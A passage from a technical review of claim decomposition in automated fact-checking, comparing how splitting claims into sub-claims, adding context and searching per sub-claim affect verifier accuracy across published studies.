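Without repair, the fine splitter did worse than the whole-text check on all three datasets. With repair, both splitters beat the whole-text check on all three, though by only 0.1 to 3.0 points. Bad splits therefore seem to cause at least part of the loss. However, the repair step could also leave a text whole if it classified splitting as unnecessary, which may account for some of the improvement. The datasets are also small, so three points on FELM is only about five or six answers.

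No combination of splitter and verifier that Hu and colleagues tried on the political claims in ClaimDecomp scored above 62%. Neither method judged these claims much better than chance, which matters more than how to split them.

### Longer texts gain more from splitting

The trade-off formula of Hu and colleagues implies that splitting should pay off more on complex texts. They tested this in three ways.

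The researchers first lengthened the WiCE claims by adding the preceding sentences from Wikipedia. The three splitters had lowered MiniCheck's balanced accuracy by 3.2 to 8.9 points on the original claims, but raised it by 0.1 to 1.0 points on the longer ones. However, MiniCheck's accuracy on whole texts had fallen from 80.0% to 55.5%, so the splitters were improving on a checker that did little better than chance. The researchers also kept the original labels, although an added sentence could itself be unsupported.

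Next they cut the FELM answers into short claims. Two of the three splitters had gained about two points with MiniCheck on the full answers, but all three lost between 1.0 and 3.1 points on the short claims.

In the third test, GPT-4o had to split each of the texts described earlier, which contained one to nine statements, into an exact number of sub-claims. For texts with one statement, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 when unsplit to 0.85 with nine sub-claims. For texts with five statements, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with three or four sub-claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine. For the longest texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six sub-claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. Hu and colleagues conclude that the number of sub-claims should not exceed the number of statements in the text.

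How large these gains look depends on the score used. On the full FELM answers, the fine splitter raised MiniCheck's F1 from 0.48 to 0.68, but balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 56.8% to 56.3%. The published figures imply that MiniCheck accepted 42 more correct answers after splitting, but also 37 more incorrect ones. It became much more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. F1 still rose because here it measures only how well the checker handles supported answers.

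Splitting usually makes a checker stricter, so it is surprising that MiniCheck became more lenient. MiniCheck had rejected most long answers, including correct ones, when it checked them whole, and the harmonic mean is a lenient way to combine scores when an answer has many parts. With the same fine splits, GPT-4o-mini became stricter, accepting 47% of correct answers, down from 79%.

### Whether the gain shrinks as models improve

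Hu and colleagues also conclude that splitting helps weak verifiers and tends to hurt strong ones. Their detailed results cover three splitters on up to four datasets. The table summarizes how balanced accuracy changes when GPT-4o-mini splits the claims.

| Verifier | Combinations tested | Combinations that gained | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 12 | 11 | +2.5 points |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 12 | 3 | −1.3 points |
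| GPT-4o-mini | 9 | 3 | −1.1 points |

AlignScore improved with splitting almost every time, but it started between 50% and 55% and never rose above 57%. This is a weak argument for splitting, since anyone able to use a better verifier would gain much more by switching to it. Hu and colleagues also cite the original FELM study, which found that splitting answers into claims improved ChatGPT's accuracy and reduced GPT-4's.

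Other results don't fit this pattern. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, the two weakest verifiers lost the most from splitting, and GPT-4, the strongest, gained slightly. GPT-4o-mini did better with splitting in the test by Mitra and colleagues but usually worse in the tests by Hu and colleagues. The verifier was nominally the same, so the difference must come from something else, such as the claims, the splits or the evidence. Mitra and colleagues supplied the correct evidence, while Hu and colleagues ran a new search for every sub-claim.

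Of the models Zhang tested, Opus 4.6 gained the least from splitting on misconceptions (0.5 points) and lost the least on incomplete answers (7.3 points on ASQA and 1.8 on QAMPARI). A strong model may do much the same checking however the prompt is worded, which would explain both results. But Opus 4.6 had only three points left to gain on misconceptions, and Sonnet 4.6 gained three points there, so results from four models aren't enough to confirm this.

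The comparison also becomes less clear with newer models, because a model that reasons before it answers may go through a claim part by part without being told to. Zhang points out that an instruction not to split limits what the model writes but doesn't control what it computes. Chungkham and colleagues similarly argue that repeated reasoning makes splitting redundant. If they are right, each part still needs to be checked, but a better model may do this without a separate splitting step.

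If the trade-off works as Hu and colleagues describe, better models should raise how complex a claim must be before splitting helps. Splitting might then no longer help with a three-part claim but still help with a 30-part answer. None of these comparisons tests this directly, because the only one with 2026 models uses question-answering datasets and does all the splitting inside a single prompt. The most informative next experiment would test a current model on long, natural texts, giving both methods the same evidence and checking each sub-claim separately.

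### The comparisons side by side

Changes are in percentage points of accuracy or balanced accuracy unless the table says otherwise. A plus sign means that splitting did better.

| Study | Verifier | Claims and evidence | How the verdicts combine | Effect of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamoi and colleagues | Pretrained inference model | Wikipedia claims | Harmonic mean | Gain |
| Mitra and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 733 complex claims, correct evidence supplied | All must hold | Gain that grows with the number of sub-claims |
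| Tran and colleagues | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | Five datasets, retrieved evidence | Majority or any refuted (the paper gives both) | +0.2 to +25.8 |
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-4 and seven small models | About 13,000 claims, documents supplied | All must hold | +0.3 for GPT-4, −3.3 to +1.2 for the others |
| Huang | Seven small models | Same claims and documents | All must hold | −6.6 to −0.2 |
| Chungkham and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts per claim | 2,495 numerical claims, three retrieved snippets | The model decides | Macro-F1 +0.002 by majority, −0.015 with best-of-N |
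| Chungkham | Llama 3.1 8B and others | Numerical claims from the same dataset | The model decides | Gain on conflicting claims, possible loss on true ones |
| Zhang | Four models, including Opus 4.6 | Answers to 600 questions, reference supplied, one call | The model decides | +0.5 to +3.3 on misconceptions, −15.5 to −1.8 on incomplete answers |
| Hu and colleagues | AlignScore, MiniCheck (7B), GPT-4o-mini | Four datasets, separate search for each sub-claim | Harmonic mean | Mostly gains for AlignScore, mostly losses for the other two |

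## Experiments on how finely to split and how much context to keep

A small sub-claim gives a verifier less to judge at once, but it is more likely to lose words that determine its meaning. Liu and colleagues, who published the TriQua system in August 2026, start with the example claim that, as of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. A decomposer could leave this claim whole or split it into two or three parts.

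| Sub-claims | Share supported if only the year is wrong |
|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0 of 1 |
| France had a population of 64.5 million in 2026. / The figure of 64.5 million excludes overseas departments. | 1 of 2 |
| France has a population of 64.5 million. / The figure is for 2026. / The figure excludes overseas departments. | 2 of 3 |

When the sentence is split into three parts, the verdicts show that only the year is wrong. But the first part no longer mentions that the overseas departments are excluded. A source that counts them gives a higher figure, so a verifier that finds it may reject a correct statement. Checking the sentence whole avoids that mistake but gives one verdict for three details.

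### Different verifiers prefer different sizes

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure the size of a sub-claim by its atomicity:

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the sub-claim)

A sub-claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, one with two facts has 1, and one with four has 2. Despite the name, a higher value means a coarser sub-claim. A value of −1 means the sub-claim is partly trivial, such as "String exists", taken from a statement that *The String* is a collection of poetry.

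The researchers took facts that Min and colleagues' annotators had labeled in biographies by ChatGPT and PerplexityAI and repeatedly merged them in pairs, making claims of up to 16 facts. They then measured each verifier's confidence, defined as the gap between the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false". With retrieved passages as evidence, confidence was highest at one fact per claim for Llama 3 8B, two for an older 7-billion-parameter Llama, and four for a T5 model trained for this task. A prompt that always splits text into single facts therefore suits only some verifiers.

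Lu and colleagues train a small network to decide, from the current list of sub-claims, whether to split the next one. If it does, a large language model cuts the sub-claim in two and the verifier checks both halves. The network's reward is the verifier's average confidence in the halves minus its confidence in the original. If the confidence was 0.4 before the split and is 0.6 and 0.8 for the halves, the reward is 0.3. The process handles larger sub-claims first and stops when the network splits none of them. Reinforcement learning makes choices that led to high rewards more likely. Nobody has to label the new sub-claims, because confidence can be computed without knowing the right answer.

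The baselines were Min and colleagues' prompt, a variant of it that splits even further, the Claim-Split prompt from WiCE, and the splitter based on Russell's logical atomism. On claims with two or four facts, the learned policy raised confidence by 0.07 on average and accuracy by 0.12, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

However, accuracy improved only on the claims from PerplexityAI. Lu and colleagues describe the improvement on ChatGPT's claims as negligible, but their published figures average out to a loss of about 0.11, which nearly cancels the gain. The policy may have just made the verifier more lenient. When the verifier worked from a few example verdicts instead of retrieved passages, all four baselines had an accuracy of exactly 0.835 on ChatGPT's four-fact claims, and three of them had exactly 0.392 on PerplexityAI's. Most likely, the verifier rejected every claim, which was right for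 most of ChatGPT's claims and wrong for most of PerplexityAI's. If so, a pipeline that accepts more claims would do better on PerplexityAI's and worse on ChatGPT's, as the learned policy did, with accuracies of 0.464 on PerplexityAI's and 0.750 on ChatGPT's.

Training on confidence rewards increases in a verifier's confidence even when its accuracy does not improve. Confidence seemed a reasonable substitute for accuracy because the two correlated strongly across their tests (0.88).

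### Training the splitter on quality as well

Magomere and colleagues train the decomposer, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first on examples written by a Llama model about 50 times larger, and then by rewarding it equally for correct verdicts, good sub-claims and correct formatting. For each sentence, the decomposer finds what can be checked, adds missing context, identifies relations such as cause or comparison, and then writes the sub-claims.

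The verifier part of the reward compares the verdict with the sentence's correct label. It equals 1 − (p − l)², where p is the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities for the sub-claims, and l is 1 for a supported sentence and 0 otherwise. If p is 0.7, the reward is 0.91 for a supported sentence and 0.51 for an unsupported one. Unlike confidence, this reward falls when the verifier is confident but wrong. For the quality part, a language model grades each sub-claim using a checklist that covers whether it keeps necessary qualifiers, names what it refers to and adds no information.

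They tested the result on biography claims of two sizes from ChatGPT and PerplexityAI and on two sets of longer chatbot answers.

| Splitter | Average sub-claims per input | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues' prompt | 22.9 | 64.3% |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.3 | 69.6% |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained splitter | 8.1 | 71.4% |
| Lu and colleagues' policy | 1.7 | 64.7% |

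Splitters of intermediate fineness did best, with the finest and coarsest about seven points behind. The comparison with Lu and colleagues' policy isn't quite fair, because that policy ran with its original, weaker verifier. Still, its results fit the suspicion about leniency: on the longest answers, it accepted 94% of the supported ones but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones, while the trained splitter accepted 61% and caught 50%. The main result is a macro-F1 of 71.75%, but some of the published F1 scores can't be macro-F1. For example, Lu and colleagues' policy is listed at 67.6% on the longest answers, which is higher than macro-F1 can be when only 8% of unsupported answers are caught.

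Training helped mainly on text like the training data. Compared with the same model and prompt without training, F1 rose by 2.0 to 7.5 points on the four biography sets but fell by about one point on both sets of longer answers. This gap was wider when training rewarded only format and agreement with the verifier. That version scored almost as well as the full method on PerplexityAI's sentences, which it split into an average of 1.5 sub-claims each, but its F1 on one set of longer answers was 64.9%, against 68.6% without training. The checklist and the larger model's examples seem to keep the splitter from adapting too closely to one verifier. With a different verifier, the fully trained splitter still beat the untrained one on macro-F1 in five of six tests.

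### Adding just enough context

Adding context back to a sub-claim makes it longer, which may undo the splitting. *Molecular Facts* proposes two criteria for how much context to add. Decontextuality requires that the sub-claim mean the same thing on its own as it did in the original text, which is close to FactLens's sufficiency measure. Minimality requires choosing, from the rewrites that meet the first criterion, the one that the most documents would fully support.

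For example, "she" in a sub-claim might refer to Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. Her name alone could match somebody else, so "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is a better replacement. Adding that she was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF would identify her beyond doubt, but a verifier might then reject the sub-claim because many documents about her don't give her birth date. The proposed method prompts GPT-4 to judge whether several people or places share the name and, if so, to add a distinguishing detail, such as a profession or location.

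Gunjal and Durrett tested their method on 726 sub-claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page. They also inspected 25 rewrites from each method by hand.

| Rewriting method | Accuracy | Accuracy on unsupported sub-claims | Average length in words | Rewrites with the right amount of context |
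|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 | not tested |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 | 4 of 25 |
| SAFE | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 | 6 of 25 |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 | 13 of 25 |

Adding any context helped, and the simple prompt had the highest overall accuracy. The evidence for molecular facts therefore comes from the results on unsupported sub-claims and a very small manual check. Even the best method misjudged most unsupported sub-claims, though these names are harder than usual.

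Another experiment measured the harm from adding too much context to a sub-claim. For example, "The album was released in 2018" was rewritten to specify the compilation album *Blackpink in Your Area*. The researchers had a model write evidence that confirmed the date but didn't mention that the album was a compilation. A verifier could then reject the longer sub-claim even though the evidence supported the release date. After a hand check, the researchers attributed this problem to 1.7% of the sub-claims from SAFE's rewriting method and 9.6% of those from the simple prompt. For biographies with 30 sub-claims each, that would be about one wrongly rejected sub-claim every two biographies with SAFE and three per biography with the simple prompt, if the evidence always had such gaps.

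### Showing the context without checking it

*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the verifier both the short sub-claim and a version with context, and instructs it to judge only the short one. One biography's sub-claim was "He began his wrestling career". The version with context named the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera but added the real name of a different wrestler. A verifier that saw only the longer version rejected it, but when given both versions, it correctly accepted the short sub-claim. The wrong name then has to be checked in a sub-claim of its own, or it will be missed.

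Context can also expose an error. The statement that "the sitcom" had Matthew Perry as a lead actor passed when checked without context, because he did star in a sitcom. It failed when the check included the fact that the text was about *The Matt Payne Show*.

Context has a large effect on scores. Using biographies from 12 models, Wanner and colleagues kept the same sub-claims, about 43 per biography, and changed only what the verifier saw. Average factual precision was 33.0% with the bare sub-claims, 41.5% when the verifier also saw the original sentence, and 46.4% when it saw a version of each sub-claim with context added. Adding context to each sentence before splitting it, and showing that sentence to the verifier, raised the score to 61.5%. Part of this last increase may come from repetition, since the same background fact can appear in sub-claims from several sentences. Removing duplicates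 with Core lowered the score to 59.2%.

In a matched comparison with another splitter, adding context changed 17% of the verdicts, nearly always from false to true. Many of the sub-claims without context began with "he" or "she", so many of these changes are probably corrections. But the evidence that the new verdicts are better consists of examples rather than a comparison with human labels, and the verifier was an old 7-billion-parameter model. The added context could also have made the verifier too likely to judge claims true.

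### Forcing claims into fixed slots

A splitter can also impose a structure that the claim doesn't have. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) tested a splitter that looks for who, what, when, where, why and how in each claim and finds evidence for each slot separately. It can leave slots empty, but it still breaks up claims that contain a single fact. The paper compared this method with checking claims whole, with atomic splitting, and with SIFT, a repaired version that rechecks the passages found for the slots against the full claim before giving a verdict.

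The table shows accuracy with two small models, both on FEVER's short claims and averaged across four datasets. The averages are recalculated from the published results.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, FEVER | Qwen3-4B, all four | Gemma2-9B, FEVER | Gemma2-9B, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 88.2% | 71.9% | 88.7% | 75.4% |
| Fixed slots | 64.6% | 62.1% | 61.1% | 65.6% |
| Fixed slots with a second check (SIFT) | 84.5% | 71.6% | 78.7% | 73.4% |
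| Atomic splitting | 87.2% | 70.9% | 93.3% | 77.0% |

Fixed slots lowered Gemma2-9B's accuracy on FEVER by 27.6 points, while atomic splitting raised it by 4.6, probably because atomic splitting leaves most single-fact claims nearly intact. The second check recovered an average of 53.2% of the accuracy lost to fixed slots across the ten model-dataset combinations where slots did worse than the whole-claim check. So most of the loss came from the rigid form and the missing context, not from splitting itself. Dey and Collomosse keep the slots because a later step in their system uses fixed rules that depend on them.

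Their other contribution is a test of whether the evidence justifies the verdict. A verifier may correctly label a claim "supported" while citing a passage about the right event on the wrong date. It may also combine documents that each support one part of the claim but describe different events, much like the biographies that merge two people. The test, which they call the warranted supports proportion (WSP), uses a separate language inference model:

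WSP = ("supported" verdicts whose cited evidence entails the full claim) / (all "supported" verdicts)

On a dataset of claims with several retrieved documents, Llama 3.1 8B had 67.4% accuracy and a WSP of only 29.7% when it checked claims whole. With SIFT, its accuracy was 53.8% and its WSP was 68.1%. A checker can raise its WSP by labeling fewer claims "supported", so the two numbers need to be read together. Because they measure different things, a reader who wants to inspect the evidence may prefer SIFT, even though it gets fewer labels right.

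To validate the test, Dey and Collomosse applied it to 2,036 "supported" verdicts on FEVER and SciFact, using evidence sentences that people had selected. The human label was also "supported" for 76% of these verdicts, and for 97.8% of those whose evidence passed the test. The evidence passed for 79% of the correct verdicts and 5.6% of the incorrect ones, so a low WSP may partly result from the test rejecting some correct verdicts. This check used single, clean sentences, so the test may be less reliable on the mixed evidence that a search returns.

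### Keeping details attached to a core fact

TriQua divides a sentence into small units but keeps them together for checking. It stores the sentence about France as one core fact, that the country has a population of 64.5 million, with the year and the exclusion attached as details. Retrieval and verification use all three parts together, but the verifier marks which part is wrong, and each part counts separately in the score. If only the year is wrong, the sentence therefore scores two out of three, as it would under the finest split, but the verifier always checks the population figure together with its conditions.

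Liu and colleagues compared TriQua's scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies with scores based on human labels. Across five recent open models, TriQua's scores differed from the human-based scores by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 to 9.0 for VeriScore, which keeps details inside longer sub-claims. When they counted each of TriQua's facts as a single unit, the difference rose to between 9.2 and 10.1 points. The human score is a share of atomic facts, so a method that counts small units has a built-in advantage.

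The TriQua experiments also compared overall verdicts on short claims, using 2026 models and supplied evidence. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, F1 was 86.2% when it checked claims whole, 85.9% with TriQua, 83.6% with VeriScore and 81.1% with a method using only bare three-part facts. With a smaller Qwen3.5 model, whole-claim checking led TriQua by about four points. Under the rule that every part must hold, TriQua scores lower mainly because it rejects supported claims. Keeping the context attached recovers much of the performance lost by splitting, but it doesn't make splitting better than having a strong model read a short claim whole with good evidence.

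### Splitting only some sentences

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) decides for each sentence whether to split it. A model lists the people, things and dates in the sentence and links any two that the sentence connects with a checkable fact. If everything is connected and no two items are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the sentence whole. Otherwise, it judges each link separately, with the full sentence as context. If the evidence leaves some links unsettled, the system groups them into new claims and searches again.

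One comparison ran three systems with GPT-4o-mini on 2,468 sentences that all of them covered. At deciding whether a sentence had support, ElementCheck had a balanced accuracy of 73.8%, about the same as VeriScore's 74.4%, while FastFact, a cheaper pipeline, had 65.1%. When the systems also had to distinguish refuted sentences from unsettled ones, ElementCheck led with 57.1%, against 51.8% for VeriScore and 48.0% for FastFact. So its advantage over VeriScore comes from telling refuted sentences from unsettled ones.

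In a separate test, sending only the complex sentences to the detailed check reduced the share that needed a second round from 59% to 21%, with no loss of balanced accuracy. The rule for choosing them seems to matter less. When Wang and colleagues fixed the share of sentences that got the detailed check at 37%, ElementCheck's rule scored 66.1%, while choosing by sentence length, by the number of items or at random scored between 65.1% and 65.7%. A difference of at most one point over random choice is weak evidence that a diagram of the sentence can identify what needs splitting. Much of the reduction may come from splitting fewer sentences, whichever ones are chosen.

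### Choosing a granularity

It is safest not to split a claim that states one fact. For longer text, about two or three sub-claims per sentence is a reasonable starting point. The best splitter in Magomere and colleagues' comparison produced about 2.4 sub-claims per sentence, whereas Min and colleagues' prompt produced about 11. The right number still depends on the sentence, and the type of text can help in choosing it. *MedSNIP* (2026), a medical fact-checking benchmark, splits a list of three side effects into three sub-claims because each can be true or false on its own. For clinical case descriptions, its instructions are to keep a causal chain together and default to one sub-claim per sentence. These are design rules, not experimental findings, but they fit the evidence that splitting does the most harm when it cuts a condition or a causal link.

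How much context the verifier is given may matter more than the exact number of parts. Including the full sentence takes little extra work, and each sub-claim then doesn't have to contain every detail. It also lets a system check a larger unit than the one it reports on, as TriQua does. Someone who needs only an overall verdict has less reason to get a separate verdict on each part.

Any setting needs to be tested with the verifier that will use it, on labeled text like the text it will check. The test should report separately how many supported and unsupported claims the system gets right. Lu and colleagues' policy raised accuracy by 0.12 on one model's claims and lowered it by about as much on another's, so averaging the two would have hidden both changes.

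## Experiments on finding evidence for each sub-claim

*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a claim that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, broke election rules by addressing a rally in Howrah on April 6, 2021. Checking it requires finding out whether the rally took place, how long before a vote campaigning must stop (48 hours) and when that part of Howrah voted (April 10). A search for the whole claim will mostly return reports of the rally, because those pages share the most words with it. A page with the voting schedule may not mention the rally, so it would rank low. Searching for each fact separately is more likely to find all three.

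Several teams have tested whether separate searches help in practice, with mixed results.

### How narrow searches go wrong

*Towards Improving Retrieval for the Verification of Natural Numerical Claims*, a master's thesis (Prabhu, 2024), examined about 25 wrong verdicts for each of several search methods. When the system searched for the whole claim, in 12 cases the evidence did not cover something stated outright in the claim. In 11 of those, the results all contained nearly the same information. For example, one claim was that the Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte had insisted no country could diminish a 2016 ruling on the South China Sea. The search found articles confirming the statement, but none about the times he had played the ruling down.

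When the system split claims into short statements and searched for each one, the evidence missed a stated point almost as often (11 cases). This time, only six cases were due to near-identical results, and the other five were due to irrelevant ones. For example, Jimmy Carter had said that the Southern Baptist Convention voted 13 years earlier that women were inferior and had to be subservient to their husbands. One query said only that the Convention "voted 13 years ago", which fits any vote it held that year. The results included a survey about women pastors and a general introduction to the Convention, but not its declaration that wives should "submit graciously".

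Narrow searches also miss context that their queries don't cover. One politician said that federal spending had risen by nearly 30% and the national debt by almost 50% since Barack Obama took office. Each figure had its own query, and both figures were correct, but neither query covered the financial crisis, which Prabhu considers the missing context.

### When one search needs the answer to another

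Some sub-claims can't be searched for until the system has checked another one. Take the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada. A search for the director's birthplace needs his name, which the claim doesn't give. ProgramFC, a system by Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, handles this by writing a short program:

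1. Verify that James Cameron was born in Canada.
2. Ask who directed *Interstellar* and store the answer.
3. Verify that the person in the stored answer, Christopher Nolan, was born in Canada.
4. Call the claim true only if steps 1 and 3 both came out true.

Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, writes the program. FLAN-T5, a smaller open model, answers the questions and verifies the statements, using Wikipedia paragraphs found by a keyword search for each step. Pan and colleagues compared this with a single search for the whole claim, measuring recall, the share of the required paragraphs that appeared in the top ten results. Searching step by step improved recall on every set of claims, with the biggest improvement, 37.1%, on claims that take four linked facts to check.

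Better recall should also lead to better verdicts. The table shows macro-F1 when FLAN-T5 judged the whole claim and when it followed one program. Both were tested first with the correct evidence supplied and then with retrieved evidence. HOVER and FEVEROUS are sets of complex claims based on Wikipedia.

| Claims | Evidence supplied: whole / program | Evidence retrieved: whole / program |
|---|---|---|
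| HOVER, two linked facts | 0.737 / 0.741 | 0.690 / 0.694 |
| HOVER, three linked facts | 0.657 / 0.661 | 0.602 / 0.606 |
| HOVER, four linked facts | 0.581 / 0.657 | 0.554 / 0.592 |
| FEVEROUS | 0.908 / 0.918 | 0.637 / 0.678 |

Much of the program's gain seems to come from easier reasoning, because the gain averages about 0.02 over the four sets whether evidence is supplied or retrieved. If the main benefit were finding better evidence, the gain should be larger with retrieved evidence. It is larger on FEVEROUS, but on the four-fact claims, where recall improved most, the gain was 0.076 with supplied evidence and only 0.037 with retrieved evidence.

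Longer chains also give the program more chances to go wrong. The program was faulty in 29 of 100 wrong verdicts on two-fact claims and in 77 of 100 on four-fact claims. An early mistake carries into later steps, so if step 2 returns the wrong director, step 3 looks up the wrong person's birthplace. HOVER claims are also relatively easy to plan for, since the steps mostly follow the wording. Pan and colleagues found that Codex struggled with claims like "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop", where the program has to compare two dates that the claim doesn't mention.

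### Political claims on the open web

The strongest result in favor of separate searches comes from *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which used the PolitiFact claims in ClaimDecomp. A language model wrote ten yes-or-no sub-questions for each claim, and the system searched Bing for each sub-question. It then selected and summarized the most relevant passages, and a small trained model chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings.

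The system could use only pages published before the claim, and none from fact-checking sites. One claim was that emergency-room visits for illnesses like salmonella had spiked after San Francisco banned plastic grocery bags. The search for evidence found an older article about a study that attributed a 46% rise in deaths from foodborne illness to the ban. It also found an article that called the evidence shaky and cited a PolitiFact rating, but the system had to ignore that article because it came out a month after the claim. Lifting both restrictions raised accuracy from 33.0% to 49.0%, largely because the system could then use checking that other people had already done.

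The table compares search methods under both restrictions on 200 test claims. The last column gives the average distance from PolitiFact's rating, in steps on its six-step scale.

| What the system searched for | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (rating from the claim alone) | 25.5% | 0.275 | 1.12 |
| The whole claim | 24.5% | 0.180 | 1.15 |
| Sub-questions written by people, about three per claim | 27.5% | 0.281 | 1.05 |
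| Sub-questions written by a model, ten per claim | 33.0% | 0.345 | 0.99 |

Searching for the whole claim was no better than not searching. Searching with ten sub-questions nearly doubled macro-F1 compared with the whole-claim search, but it also meant ten searches instead of one, each returning up to ten pages, so the system had far more material to choose from. The extra material seems to matter a lot, because three good human-written questions did worse than ten from a model, even though the human writers had read PolitiFact's explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest the same reason. A fairer test would also run ten searches for the whole claim, worded in different ways.

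Once the pages had been retrieved, splitting the claim into sub-questions made no clear difference. Picking passages with the whole claim gave a macro-F1 of 0.356, compared with 0.345 for the sub-questions. The passages were long enough to include the relevant part either way.

Even the best version often failed to find the evidence it needed. Annotators tried to answer the human-written sub-questions for 50 claims from the summaries. They could fully answer 43% of the questions and partly answer 21%, but couldn't answer the other 36%. Of the 50 claims, 36 had at least one unanswerable question. Some answers weren't on the web outside fact-checking sites, and finding them might have meant phoning or emailing someone. Splitting the claim differently wouldn't help in those cases. A pipeline without a "not enough evidence" label has to guess whenever evidence is missing.

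### Searching several times for one fact

*PASS-FC* (2025) describes how SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks an answer. A language model splits the answer into self-contained facts, drops those irrelevant to the question, and writes a series of Google queries for each remaining fact. By default, SAFE runs five queries per fact before giving a verdict.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested SAFE on 786 facts from biographies. Three people, who could use the whole internet, labeled each fact, and SAFE agreed with the majority 84.5% of the time. The method of Min and colleagues, which relies on a single Wikipedia page, agreed only 70.0% of the time. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia page says so but Flaherty's doesn't,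 so a search can find evidence that a check against Flaherty's page would miss.

Searching for evidence on each fact helped, but running five searches per fact may not have helped further. Zhao and colleagues found many duplicate results in SAFE's searches. Their own system, BAFE, first checks a Wikipedia page and runs one Google search only if the page doesn't support the fact. It agreed with people 89.3% of the time. However, they designed BAFE themselves, and it uses different sources as well as fewer searches, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of searches.

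Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) found the same repetition in *FIRE*. Their model kept writing near-identical queries even when they told it to look for something new, and prompting it for more variety didn't help. Stopping after two similar queries or results in a row cut search costs by about a third with no loss of accuracy.

FIRE also lets the model decide whether to search. If the model is confident, it gives a verdict. Otherwise it writes another query, up to a limit. With GPT-4o, FIRE's F1 scores on three datasets were within 0.03 of SAFE's, at about a fifth of the search cost. But GPT-4o without search did at least as well as SAFE on two of the three. Those two datasets mostly contain facts the model already knew, so they are a poor test of search methods. On the third, F1 for false claims was 0.71 with SAFE and 0.57 with GPT-4o without search.

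### Better searches, slightly better verdicts

V and colleagues compared several ways of splitting claims, using QuanTemp++, a set of real claims about quantities and dates with a collection of about 166,000 evidence snippets. One method writes yes-or-no questions in the style of ClaimDecomp, and another writes short statements in the style of ProgramFC. QGen is a small model trained to write search queries. FCDecomp has GPT-3.5 write the queries after reading the published fact-check, which a real checker wouldn't have, so it serves as an upper bound.

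The table shows how much of the relevant evidence appeared in the top 10 and top 100 results, followed by the scores of a small trained verifier that read the top three.

| Search method | Recall, top 10 | Recall, top 100 | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | F1, conflicting claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 0.32 | 0.51 | 66.5% | 0.553 | 0.310 |
| ClaimDecomp-style questions | 0.32 | 0.57 | 64.6% | 0.565 | 0.358 |
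| ProgramFC-style statements | 0.31 | 0.52 | 65.7% | 0.566 | 0.372 |
| QGen | 0.31 | 0.56 | 66.3% | 0.573 | 0.370 |
| FCDecomp (has read the fact-check) | 0.54 | 0.82 | 66.5% | 0.589 | 0.503 |

Without the fact-check, splitting claims did not increase the amount of relevant evidence in the top ten results. It did increase the amount in the top 100, but most of that was not passed to the verifier. FCDecomp's lead in recall is partly due to the dataset, which counts a snippet as relevant if FCDecomp's own queries found it. Equally good evidence found only by other queries would not count.

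The verdicts are therefore a better basis for comparison. Without the fact-check, splitting claims raised verdict macro-F1 by only 0.012 to 0.020, and only QGen's gain was statistically significant. None of the methods improved accuracy. The gains came from conflicting claims, which are partly true and partly false and so require evidence on both sides. In Prabhu's breakdown of the same results, the gains were larger for claims about comparisons (from 0.507 to as much as 0.565) and ranges (from 0.474 to as much as 0.564), but scores for plain statistics and dates changed little.

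*QuanTemp* (2024), which introduced the original dataset, also found that splitting helped most with conflicting claims. It found that searching for the whole claim sometimes returned incomplete evidence or none. Chungkham and colleagues got the opposite result on the same test claims, perhaps because they searched only for the whole claim, though they also used a different verifier.

Recall also depends on how a system merges its search results. With FCDecomp's queries, keeping only the top result from each search gave a recall of 0.37 in the top 100, and joining the lists gave 0.67. The best method put the scores from all searches on a common scale and ranked each snippet by its highest score, which gave a recall of 0.82. This method doesn't penalize a snippet for matching only one query, as a snippet about India's campaigning rules does with the queries about Modi's rally.

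Even FCDecomp's much better evidence raised macro-F1 by only 0.036 over the whole-claim search. V and colleagues think this is probably because the verifier is bad at reasoning about numbers. A verifier of the same type reached a macro-F1 of only 0.629 even when they gave it the published fact-check.

Irrelevant text around the useful sentence can also cause errors. Gong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Noisy Crowd*, argue that language models tend to compare the overall meaning of a claim and its evidence and overlook small mismatches. Before checking the sub-claims, their system condenses each passage to the information about keywords from the claim. They use keywords rather than the full claim because a model that sees a false claim while summarizing may copy the error into its summary.

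### Giving each sub-claim its own evidence

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter and colleagues removed the search step to test how much well-matched evidence helps. They used 399 rumors posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, and news articles from within about two days of each event. A language model split the rumors into 1,169 sub-claims, and people reviewed the result. Three PhD students then labeled each sub-claim true, false or unverified and highlighted the fewest sentences that justified the label.

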